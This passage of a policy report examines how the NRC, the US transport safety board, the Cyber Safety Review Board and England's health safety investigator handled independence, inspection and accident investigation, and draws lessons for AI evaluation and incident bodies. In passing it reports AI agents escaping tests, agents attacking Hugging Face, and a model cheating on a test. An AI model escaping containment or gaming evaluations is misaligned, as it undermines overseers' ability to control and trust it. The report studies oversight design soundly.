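After Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, complained about the study, the NRC appointed a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a University of California professor. Its seven members included two scientists from national laboratories and one from the power industry's research institute. One of the laboratory scientists took a senior research job at the NRC a month before the group reported, which suggests that few people could do this kind of work.

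The group nevertheless produced a tough report in September 1978. The reviewers praised the study's method as the best available but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because failures with a common cause were hard to quantify. Rasmussen's staff had also ignored or dodged some good criticisms of the draft. The reviewers were harshest about the executive summary, which Lewis described to the commissioners as a public statement that reactors were safe.

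On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said the study's estimate of overall risk was unreliable. But the NRC also supported wider use of the method, as its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress. Staff could use it to compare two designs or to rank the ways a plant might fail. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also get the critique.

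This was a sensible compromise, but few people outside the agency noticed it. The Science News headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), was typical. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the decision as a boost for opponents of nuclear power. The NRC soon explained to a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for the whole study.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the instruments gave the operators confusing readings, and they reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but some 144,000 people left the area.

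The NRC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small faults made worse by human error. According to Longstreth and colleagues, later analysts concluded that Rasmussen's study had correctly pointed to this type of risk. So the accident helped the method's reputation, despite badly damaging the industry's.

Acceptance was still slow. In 1988 the NRC asked companies to search each of their plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used risk assessment to do it. A 1991 regulation drew on the method, and in 1995 a policy statement formally encouraged its use, twenty years after the study. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that the method is central to decisions about safety equipment and emergency planning under a new licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026.

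AI evaluators could copy the 1979 instructions, which told staff exactly what they could and could not do with an imperfect method. They may have to be even more careful about rankings, because METR's choice of scoring rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking as well as its score.

### Training people to inspect

The NRC began placing resident inspectors at plants shortly before the accident, and afterwards stationed at least two at every site. A resident sees the plant on ordinary days as well as during announced inspections, and knows which pump has had problems for months. Residents may also come to see things as the plant's staff do, so the NRC has long moved them to another site after seven years at most.

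New inspectors have to qualify before they can work alone, which usually takes more than a year. They study the regulations and plant technology, follow experienced inspectors on the job and take courses at the NRC's training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The centre has full-size copies of reactor control rooms, where trainees can watch an accident unfold on simulated instruments. At the end, a board of senior staff questions each candidate.

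After 1979 the NRC also tightened the rules for training, testing and licensing plant operators, and encouraged companies to let them practise emergencies in simulated control rooms. This was a direct response to the accident at Three Mile Island, where trained operators had misread their instruments.

An AI evaluation body could train examiners in a similar way and at much lower cost. A trainee could use the logs from AISI's Inspect software to score an old test in which a model had cheated, then compare the result with an experienced examiner's. If qualified examiners still disagreed, the written method would need revision.

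For a long time, formal training did not make inspectors consistent. Social scientists hired by the NRC in 1982 to study its management found that staff judged companies subjectively and assessed plants without adequate training. In 1994 consultants hired by several power companies reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41 percent of the plant employees they surveyed had described retribution for refusing NRC requests. The companies had an interest in that finding, but the NRC's own inspector general partly confirmed it a year later. Policy required inspectors to concentrate on the most important safety problems, but they had no clear idea how to do so.

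Others thought the NRC was too lenient. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticised it for letting safety deficiencies go uncorrected at some plants. An agency whose examiners lack a common standard can easily be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, because so much depends on which examiner does the inspection.

The NRC introduced a better system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in 2000, after a two-year project with the industry and trials at eight reactors. It grades each problem by its importance to safety, using risk assessment where possible. A problem graded green adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, while one graded red adds more than one in ten thousand. The grade determines how closely the NRC watches the plant afterwards. Longstreth and colleagues report that the industry praised the new system, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the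 Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of nuclear power.

The NRC took 25 years to reach this point, even though it started with experienced staff and a technology that changed slowly, advantages that AI evaluation bodies lack.

### The industry's own inspectors

Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. They pay for it and lend it many of its experts. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. He brought the nuclear navy's emphasis on training and procedure to an industry that had tended to treat reactors like any other power station.

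Teams from the institute visit each plant, observe the staff at work and grade the plant's performance. The institute also accredits training programmes and circulates lessons from equipment failures. That last job met an urgent need, because faults like the one at Three Mile Island had already occurred elsewhere and nobody had passed on the warning. (The NRC set up an office to review operating data for the same reason.)

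The institute cannot revoke a licence, but chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes its grades into account when setting premiums. Companies also have a strong reason to press careless operators to improve, since another bad accident could turn the public against the whole industry.

The grades are confidential, which encourages companies to be honest but means the public can't check whether the institute is doing its job. This is more acceptable because the NRC has its own inspectors at the same plants and can punish a company that ignores the institute's advice. AI developers could found a similar institute, but they compete far more directly than power companies did and would be less willing to share their mistakes. Without a public regulator behind it, such an institute would also have little power over a company that ignored it.

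### What separation changed

The NRC (2014) wrote that separating the regulator from the promoter "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" of the industry. The inquiries after Three Mile Island were more critical. President Carter's commission of experts, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the NRC had put licensing ahead of safety. Four years after the split, Kemeny's commission still saw "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top".

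The Three Mile Island accident, rather than separation, was probably the main cause of the NRC's tougher behaviour in the 1980s. The agency was already independent in 1978, yet it issued eight times as many fines in 1987. But separation may have made it easier to respond to the accident. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 without having to argue with colleagues whose job was to get reactors built. By contrast, the AEC had hurried to prevent any delay when experiments produced alarming results in 1971.

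The Kemeny commission also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, who had struggled to manage the emergency as a group. A separate inquiry, ordered by the NRC and led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, recommended the same. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power. An AI body that may have to respond to an escaped agent within hours should have one person in charge, however independent it is.

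Although the NRC is independent, Congress can still influence how it regulates through its budget. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's funding by a third unless it became less prescriptive. The NRC had already begun to change, and the oversight system it adopted two years later was an improvement.

### The commission since 2025

Congress began to move the NRC back towards promotion before President Trump's second term. In 2024 large majorities in both parties voted for a law requiring the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, commits the agency to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The NRC still has no duty to develop reactors, but its mission is no longer only about safety.

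On 23 May 2025 Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" in an executive order that required the agency to rewrite its regulations, decide on reactor licences within 18 months and reorganise with fewer staff outside licensing. The White House told reporters that the orders Trump signed that day would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. In June Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under Biden. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that the Court made such dismissals easier a year later, and that critics say the president could use the ruling against the NRC.

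Trump also told the Energy and Defense Departments to approve reactors on federal land under their own authority, without a direct role for the NRC. This restores part of the arrangement Congress abolished in 1974, because the Energy Department both promotes nuclear power and approves these reactors. A company that wants to sell the same design commercially still needs an NRC licence. Under a rule finalised in October 2026, the company can use test data from the departments' projects but must explain how its commercial plant differs from the tested one (ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

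The NRC insists it will continue to review each application independently. That takes experienced staff, and the agency has been losing them faster than usual. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts in fiscal year 2027. A regulator can keep its legal powers and still become less independent in practice if its staff know too little to challenge an applicant.

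Two further rules followed in November, one of which sets strict deadlines for hearings in which members of the public or other groups challenge a licence. It applies to cases announced from 3 December. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit which non-lawyers could represent challengers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The other narrows the work of the safeguards committee, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956. Unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues from February 2027. It will stop reviewing licence renewals and the NRC's research programme, and it will lose the right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. These details come from The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

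There is a reasonable case for some of these changes, since reviewing familiar designs takes time the committee could spend on new ones, and applicants did wait a long time for licences. But Longstreth and colleagues, who want more nuclear power and support many of the reforms, warn that with too much restructuring the agency could slow down and lose the public's trust. Most of the new rules are too recent for anyone to know whether they have made reactors less safe.

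The NRC could shrink the committee's role by rule because the 1957 law left out so many details. The law limited the committee to 15 members but set no minimum, and many of the committee's later powers came from the NRC's own regulations. If Congress creates an expert panel to check an AI evaluation body, the law should specify which reviews the panel must carry out and guarantee its right to publish them.

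## Accident investigators: the US transport safety board and the cyber review board

A regulator that investigates an accident may find that its own rules or inspectors helped to cause it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked an outside lawyer to lead its inquiry into Three Mile Island, but it normally investigates incidents itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* argues that this practice gives the NRC the same conflict of interest that Congress removed from American transport in the 1970s.

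Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independent. The board finds out why accidents happen and recommends ways to prevent them, but it cannot write a rule, fine an airline or ground a plane. Its staff of about 400 covers every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Other fields, including health care in England, have borrowed its methods. In autumn 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed similar boards for cyberattacks and AI.

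### Eight years inside the Department of Transportation

The safety board took over the Civil Aeronautics Board's crash investigators, so it could start work at once. The federal government had investigated air crashes since 1926, first through the Department of Commerce and from 1940 through the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. In 1966 Congress created the Department of Transportation and put the new safety board inside it. The board opened in April 1967.

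The board's new host, the Department of Transportation, also contained the agencies that regulated transport, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress tried to protect the board by giving it its own members. The Senate Government Operations Committee's *SGOC report on 1966 DOT Act* (1966) describes five members from both parties, whom the president would appoint for fixed terms with the Senate's approval. But the department still did much of the board's "housekeeping and bookkeeping", according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974). The board therefore relied on the department while investigating whether the department's own agencies had contributed to a crash.

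EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and Forensics*, an encyclopaedia article, calls the early board a political organisation that was open to manipulation. Congress made a more limited argument when it separated the board from the department. US Congress' *Public Law 93-633* (1975) finds that the board has to criticise other agencies and their officials, and can do so properly only if it is "totally separate and independent" from all of them. It does not allege that anyone interfered with an investigation. This is an argument about incentives, whereas the case against the Atomic Energy Commission included experimental results that the commission had tried to hide. The argument is still good, because a department that controls an investigator's office services can slow down an awkward inquiry without leaving much of a record.

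The board became independent on 1 April 1975, eight years after it opened. The new law let the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling may have weakened that protection. The 1966 law had set no qualifications for members, but the new law required at least two of the five to have a background in transport safety or accident investigation. The US Code now requires three technically qualified members.

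Congress also replaced the department's help by telling the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, to supply the board with offices and equipment. But nobody took over auditing the board. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) says this was partly why fraud and inefficiency in the board's finance office went unchecked for some time in the 1990s. In 2000 Congress gave the Department of Transportation's inspector general the power to audit the board's finances, but not its investigations or recommendations. An AI evaluation body that leaves its host will need a similar arrangement, preferably from the start.

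### From the crash site to the vote

After a major accident, the board sends a "go team" to the site as quickly as possible. The investigator-in-charge divides the work among groups, each of which documents one aspect of the accident and is chaired by a member of the board's staff. The board fills the groups with experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. In a plane crash, these might be the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and the pilots' union.

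The board tightly controls these outsiders. Under the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a party may not withhold relevant information. It must appoint a coordinator senior enough to get answers from the company without waiting for approval. Lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants may not take part. Only the FAA and the Coast Guard have a legal right to join investigations in their fields, and the board can expel any other party that breaks the rules.

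Each group writes up what it found before its members leave the site, and every member signs these field notes. Someone who disagrees with a detail signs anyway and records the objection. The chair later turns the notes into a factual report, which the parties can comment on but cannot block. An evaluation body could use the same procedure to record examiners' disagreements about what happened in a test without delaying the work.

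The parties leave the investigation once the facts have been gathered. They may still submit their own analysis, but the board's staff do theirs separately. The five members then usually meet in public to vote on the probable cause, which is the board's official judgement of what most likely caused the accident and can include several factors. The board also makes safety recommendations, which need not concern the probable cause, and it can issue them before the investigation ends if the danger is urgent.

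Parties cannot comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report. Their employees need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation. A manufacturer that wants to warn airlines about a defect must first show the board a draft of the warning.

Federal law keeps the transport safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use the facts that investigators collected, but not the board's conclusions. This gives companies one less reason to withhold information from investigators. The protection is incomplete because the findings still influence lawyers and the public, and a manufacturer can lose orders over them.

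### Experts with something to lose

The party system gives the board scarce expertise at low cost. The board could never employ a specialist in every aircraft, engine and signalling system, and the people who know a product best usually work for the company that made it. Companies also learn about dangerous faults sooner when their engineers take part in the investigation.

Those engineers work for potential defendants. Salon (1999) reported that critics saw this as the board's most obvious weakness and thought the board did too little to make companies disclose evidence against themselves. Defenders replied that every party had a conflict of interest, so the findings came out balanced. Airlines and manufacturers have every reason to point out each other's mistakes. The argument is weaker when the parties share an interest, for example if both would prefer to blame a dead pilot.

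The investigation into the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York in November 2001 shows how lobbying can cast doubt on a result. The Airbus plane's tail fin broke off in flight after the pilot's actions, and the board had to weigh the design of the rudder controls against the airline's pilot training as contributing factors. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former chair of the board, said Airbus and American Airlines had put intense pressure on its members over the report's wording. The staff had given training more prominence, but a divided board reordered the factors to emphasise the rudder design. Two members objected that this played down the role of training.

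The change had a reasonable explanation, since the report's new recommendations concerned the rudder system and the board had already issued others about training. Engleman Conners also insisted that lobbying had caused delays but had never changed a result. Still, the Congressional Research Service warned that people might suspect otherwise, and that the board could lose the public's trust if such decisions formed a pattern.

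The board's chairman, Jim Hall, had already asked RAND, a research organisation, to study the party system. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances despite the conflicts of interest. They worried that growing liability for crashes gave companies more to gain from influencing investigations. They wanted experts from universities and government laboratories to become full members of investigations.

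By 2007 the board had a formal agreement with NASA and close ties to military laboratories, but experts from these organizations mostly stayed in supporting roles. The board's own guidance admits outside consultants to its groups only in "extremely rare circumstances", because it wants people who know the particular product. That is a fair reason to include the manufacturer, but it does not explain why an independent engineer could not also take part.

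### Advice that a regulator can refuse

The transport safety board has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967, and recipients have carried out 82 percent of the ones it has closed. That is a high rate for an agency that cannot force recipients to comply, but it excludes recommendations that are still open, and the board itself decides which responses are acceptable. Some recipients might also have made the same changes without being asked.

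The Department of Transportation's agencies must reply in writing to each of the safety board's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons if they refuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The FAA, for example, refused to require child seats for passengers under two. It said that families who had to buy an extra ticket might drive instead, which is arguably more dangerous than flying.

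The transport safety board deliberately ignores costs when it makes recommendations, while a regulator has to consider them. This lets the board say plainly what would prevent an accident and leave someone else to decide whether it is worth the cost. That decision can take a long time. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the board urged airlines and regulators to make fuel tanks less flammable, and a decade later the FAA was still working on a rule.

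An AI investigator could work the same way, but only if someone has the authority to act on its advice. The board doesn't need enforcement power because the FAA has plenty of it. A federal AI investigator would currently have to send many of its recommendations to companies or to CAISI, and neither CAISI nor the investigator could make a company follow them.

### Too few investigators

Lebow and colleagues found that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the board's ability to lead investigations. Money and staff remained short afterwards. In 2001 the board had 2,400 cases that were more than six months old. It cut that number to 944 by early 2006, but its investigators seem to have spent more time at their desks as a result. The Government Accountability Office counted three types of aviation investigation:

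| Who did the work at the site | Cases in 2002 | Cases in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| The board's own investigators | 322 | 219 |
| FAA inspectors, on the board's behalf | 1,461 | 762 |
| Nobody, or almost nobody: staff collected data from the office | 159 | 783 |

In 2002 the FAA's inspectors did the on-site work in about three-quarters of these cases. The board was fully independent in law, but in many investigations an employee of the regulator was the first to look at the wreckage. By 2005 the FAA's share had fallen to 43 percent, mainly because staff handled far more cases by telephone. Accidents may also have become less severe, which would explain part of the change.

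The transport safety board also had trouble with training. In 2003 it opened an academy near Washington, intended for its own staff and paying students. Two years later, the classrooms were in use less than 10 percent of the time, and for 2006 the board expected to get 97 percent of its staff training elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the board had set up the academy without a strategic training plan or a list of the skills its investigators needed. The GAO later found that even after a staff survey in 2022, the board lacked full information about which skills were missing. A new AI body should decide what training its staff need before it acquires classrooms.

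Independence has not protected the board from government-wide cuts. Its staff fell from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, as people left during a federal hiring freeze. In its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, the NTSB expected more departures. A legally separate AI body would face the same risk unless Congress exempted it from such freezes.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The government tried a much lighter version of the transport board for cybersecurity. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which started work the following year. Its members were senior officials and industry security experts who kept their normal jobs. This let the government quickly recruit people it could not have hired full-time, but it also meant that some members worked for companies that competed with, or sold services to,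 the companies under review.

The review board had no power to subpoena documents or witnesses, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It still produced three reports. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and the second covered a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. The third, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

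The Microsoft report shows that a part-time board can criticise a powerful company without a subpoena. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a victim of the attack and a major customer. A company with less to lose might have refused.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the cyber review board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. No statute had established the board, so the administration did not need to ask Congress. The dismissals also removed most of the board's expertise, because the members were the experts. At the transport board, professional investigators can continue their work when the members change.

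### What the ROOT CAUSE Act borrows

On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell (Republican) and Ritchie Torres (Democrat) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks. The board would find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

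Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had proposed a separate agency in September. His board could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also study failures of regulatory oversight and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). AI companies now largely investigate their own models' escapes (SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*).

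| | Transport board | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency since 1975 | Inside Homeland Security | Inside CISA | Independent agency |
| Legal basis | Statute | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Members | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate | Part-time officials and industry experts | Bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate |
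| Getting evidence | Subpoenas, and parties that may not withhold information | Voluntary cooperation | Bill sets rules on access to information | Subpoenas |

The ROOT CAUSE Act would establish the new board by statute, like the transport board, making it harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. The new board would have no power to regulate or punish, which should make companies more willing to talk to it. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board, it would sit within Homeland Security and focus on a few major incidents.

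Sources differ on how the cyber review board would treat liability. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on its findings. ExecutiveGov's version would protect companies much more. If the board only avoids assigning liability, a plaintiff might still put its report before a jury, which the law on transport accidents forbids for the transport board's reports.

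Under the bill, a majority of the board would have to vote to open an investigation, using published criteria. The transport board has no such choice about civil aviation accidents, which the law requires it to investigate. A vote would help keep a small team from being overwhelmed, but it would also let members avoid a case that might embarrass their host.

CISA could easily be part of such a case. In June 2026 it told civilian agencies to fix the riskiest software flaws first. If an agency followed that advice and postponed a repair, and an AI agent then broke in through the flaw, the new board would have to ask whether its own host had given bad advice. Before 1975, the transport board was in the same position when it investigated accidents involving the FAA.

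CISA would also be a poor place to start the new board. It lost almost 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, and the White House plans to cut around 900 more jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability’*. In September, House Democrats proposed a law that would make the agency check whether it still has enough trained staff (MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*). The transport board could spend eight years inside a department partly because it arrived with experienced investigators. The new board would have to recruit its own and compete for them with CISA, which is short of such people itself.

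A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, could help a little by setting up a trial programme at CISA to recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities, federally funded research centres and companies. If Congress chooses CISA as host, it should give the board its own staff and budget, subpoena power and the right to publish without CISA's approval. It should also set a date for the board to separate from CISA. Markey's bill would avoid the conflict with CISA from the start, but a new agency would begin with even fewer people.

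### Investigating an escaped agent

A party system would suit the AI incidents of summer 2026 in some ways. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a public investigator could have made both companies parties to the investigation. OpenAI's engineers would have explained how the test environment worked, and Hugging Face's would have shown what the agents did once they got in. The investigator would have led both teams and barred the companies' lawyers from taking part.

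Evidence would be harder to secure after an AI agent escapes than after a plane crash. Investigators can collect wreckage and flight recorders, but the record of an agent's actions is mostly on the developer's computers. The developer could delete it by accident or choose which parts to hand over. Investigators would therefore need a law that makes companies preserve these logs and report an escape quickly.

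The bigger difference is that an AI incident may have no opposing party. Hugging Face had its own evidence and an interest in contradicting OpenAI. But if an agent escapes from a test without damaging anyone else's systems, the developer may be the only organisation that knows what happened, so the argument that everyone's conflicts of interest balance out no longer holds. Engineers from a rival developer could check the account, but they would see valuable secrets. RAND's advice to use experts from universities and government laboratories therefore makes more sense here than it did in aviation. These experts would know less about the model than its makers, but enough to notice when an explanation did not fit the logs.

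## England's health safety investigator: a start inside the health service

England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in April 2017 inside the National Health Service (NHS), without legislation of its own. Its founders knew from the start that it would have to leave the NHS. Unlike the American transport board, which had inherited trained investigators and decades of practice, the branch had to adapt other industries' methods to medicine. An independent successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), replaced it in October 2023. The government decided in July 2025 to move HSSIB into a regulator, but reversed that decision in October 2026.

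### Why MPs wanted a national investigator

In March 2015 the Public Administration Select Committee, a group of MPs, reported on how the NHS investigated its own mistakes. The health secretary estimated that 12,000 patients a year died avoidably in hospital. The NHS recorded more than 10,000 serious incidents each year and faced £26.1 billion in negligence liabilities, according to UK Parliament's *New independent investigator of clinical accidents needed, say Committee* (2015). One patient had lost a leg after staff accidentally injected her with disinfectant.

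The committee found that most local investigations were slow and preoccupied with blame or avoiding legal liability. The NHS also had no effective way to pass lessons from one hospital to the rest. Many organisations promoted safety, including the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and regulates health care in England, but none systematically and independently investigated the worst failures.

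Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the committee, had seen a similar problem in transport, where the railway's safety regulator had to investigate its own failings after a crash. He called this "hopeless" in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *End of Life Care* (2016). His committee wanted an investigator that was independent of hospitals and regulators and answered directly to Parliament. It would offer a "safe space" where staff and patients could speak without fear of reprisals. The CQC and other bodies would make sure hospitals acted on its advice.

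The committee took aviation as its model, but hospital accidents are far more common than plane crashes, and no national team could investigate 10,000 incidents a year. Hospitals would therefore keep doing most investigations, while the new body would choose a few cases by clear criteria and help improve the rest.

### A branch before a law

The government agreed in July 2015. The Department of Health's *Learning not blaming* (2015) promised an investigator that would be independent "irrespective of its location". This wording let ministers go ahead before deciding whether the investigator needed to be a separate legal entity.

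The Department of Health's expert advisers called independence the most fundamental principle of the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch and wanted Parliament to guarantee it (*Report of the Expert Advisory Group*, 2016). The branch would sometimes have to criticise the department, the Care Quality Commission and the bodies that ran the NHS. Witnesses also had to trust that it had no other job, such as regulating hospitals or paying for care. The advisers accepted that a law might take time but asked the government to begin urgently.

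By then ministers had already created the branch without a new law, using directions, which are formal instructions to an NHS body. It became part of the NHS Trust Development Authority, which oversaw hospitals and had just become part of NHS Improvement. The advisers had named NHS Improvement as one of the bodies the branch should be able to investigate. Official accounts differ on when the branch began. The UK Government's *Gov response to the Report of the JC HSSI Bill* dates it to April 2016, when ministers issued the directions, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) dates it to 2017, when it started work.

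In June 2016 MPs warned that the branch would fail without legislation (Wired-Gov, *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch will fail without legislation, say MPs*). It did not fail, but it spent six and a half years inside the health service. The government published a draft bill in 2017, but Parliament did not pass a law until 2022. Nobody had set a date for the branch to leave, and ministers probably felt less pressure to legislate once it was producing reports.

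The government also expected NHS hospitals to eventually provide a significant share of the investigator's funding, which would have made them paying customers of the body that investigated them. The MPs had wanted the health department to pay, and in practice it did.

### From aircraft to hospitals

Keith Conradi, the first chief investigator, had led Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. He appeared in that role in the Public Administration Select Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), part of the inquiry that led to the new health branch. He knew how to run investigations without seeking to blame anyone, but he needed colleagues who understood medicine.

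The expert advisers wanted investigators who knew clinical practice, health policy and human factors (the study of how equipment, tasks and working conditions affect what people do). Outside specialists would join individual cases. The branch hired from aviation and the armed forces as well as health care. This let it recruit experienced investigators when hospitals had few, though recruits from outside health care had to learn how a hospital works.

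Few people could design such a body. Carl Macrae, a safety academic, advised the MPs, sat on the expert group and then advised the team that set up the branch. He lists all three roles among his competing interests in *Investigating for improvement?*. His involvement gave the project continuity, but it also meant that someone who had recommended the model helped to build it.

Some practices from aviation investigations transferred easily to healthcare, such as asking why a system let someone make a mistake. Confidentiality was harder to transfer because hospitals have a legal duty to be honest with patients they have seriously harmed, and a nurse's account may be the only explanation a family ever gets.

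The expert group proposed a compromise in which families would receive all relevant information about the patient's care, while anything else that investigators had collected solely for their work would stay protected unless a court ordered its release. AvMA, a charity for patients harmed by medical treatment, supported this but complained in *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch to restrict information against experts’ advice* (2016) that the ministers' directions restricted what patients could learn.

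The compromise is sensible but hard to apply. If a doctor admits to having been too tired to check a dose, the family would surely consider this relevant to the patient's care, but the doctor might have been willing to say it only in confidence.

People also disagreed about what to do when someone was to blame. The expert group wanted investigators to report signs of negligence or crime to the responsible authority, and Parliament to make hiding evidence an offence. The argument returned in 2026 with the Thirlwall Inquiry, which criticised hospital leaders for acting too slowly on doctors' concerns about patient safety. Mondaq's *Has The NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?*, a law firm's commentary, interprets the inquiry as a warning that parts of the NHS may have become reluctant to hold individuals responsible. That criticism is about hospital management, so it is only weak evidence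 against a separate investigator that avoids blame.

The branch's own advisers saw another gap and, in a request HSIB published in its 2018–19 annual review, asked for more attention to the social and cultural causes of accidents. For example, a junior nurse may notice a surgeon's mistake but feel unable to mention it. An investigator used to looking for badly designed equipment could easily miss this.

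MPs had wanted the branch to set national standards for investigations and accredit local investigators. But NHS England, which runs the health service, wrote the national framework for responding to incidents, replacing one that often led investigators to blame frontline staff. The branch's successor, HSSIB, says that hundreds of local investigators and safety specialists attend its courses and that it uses the framework's tools in its own investigations. Its teachers can therefore learn from both colleagues and trainees where the written method fails. An AI evaluation body could learn in the same way if it taught companies and other testers to use the software it runs its own tests on.

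### What the host arrangement cost

The branch could promise witnesses confidentiality but could not guarantee it, because ministers' directions to an NHS body cannot override a court's power to demand evidence. The branch also relied on cooperation to get evidence. Some witnesses may have said less as a result, though nobody can know how many.

Because the branch had no statute, ministers could also easily give it more work. In 2018 it began to investigate deaths and severe brain injuries among babies around the time of birth, and some deaths of mothers. It had planned about 30 national investigations a year but expected about 1,000 of these maternity cases. Its maternity investigations replaced the hospitals' own, although the expert group had said the branch would leave most investigations to others.

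In the same annual review, the advisers praised the branch for setting up the programme so quickly but called it "a huge organisational challenge". The families had good reasons to want an outside investigator, but the programme was very different from the branch's original job of choosing a few cases for the lessons they could teach the whole country. The branch was new and still working out how to do that job when it had to hire and train far more people for the programme. AISI, which also lacks a statute, faces the same risk now that ministers have added incident response and international standards to its work.

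### What the 2022 Act changed

The Health and Care Act 2022 created HSSIB, which took over the national investigations in October 2023. By then NHS England had absorbed the branch's original host. The table compares the branch, HSSIB and the government's later plan to move the investigations again.

| | Branch, 2017–2023 | HSSIB, since October 2023 | Plan for the CQC, dropped in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
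| Position | Inside an NHS body | Separate public body | Unit inside the regulator |
| Legal basis | Ministers' directions | Act of Parliament | Act of Parliament |
| Witness evidence | Promise of confidentiality | Law bans unauthorised disclosure | Same ban, which would also apply to the rest of the CQC |
| Getting evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Power to enter premises and demand documents | Same powers |
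| Maternity cases | Added in 2018 | Moved to the CQC | Already there |

The safe space now had legal force, so HSSIB's staff may not disclose protected material except where the law allows it. HSSIB can investigate private health care as well as the NHS. Board members from outside the organisation choose its executives, as the minister Edward Argar explained in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2021). The health department still sponsors and funds HSSIB, so it gained more independence in law and appointments than in funding.

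The maternity programme went to the CQC, so the new body was much smaller than the old one. Moving the programme made sense because maternity investigators did not use the safe space, since their job was to tell each family what had happened.

After HSSIB left the health service, its leaders still had personal connections to organisations it might investigate. Its chair, Ted Baker, and its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, had both been chief inspectors at the CQC. It would have been hard to find leaders who knew the health system as well as they did but had never worked for a hospital, a regulator or the NHS.

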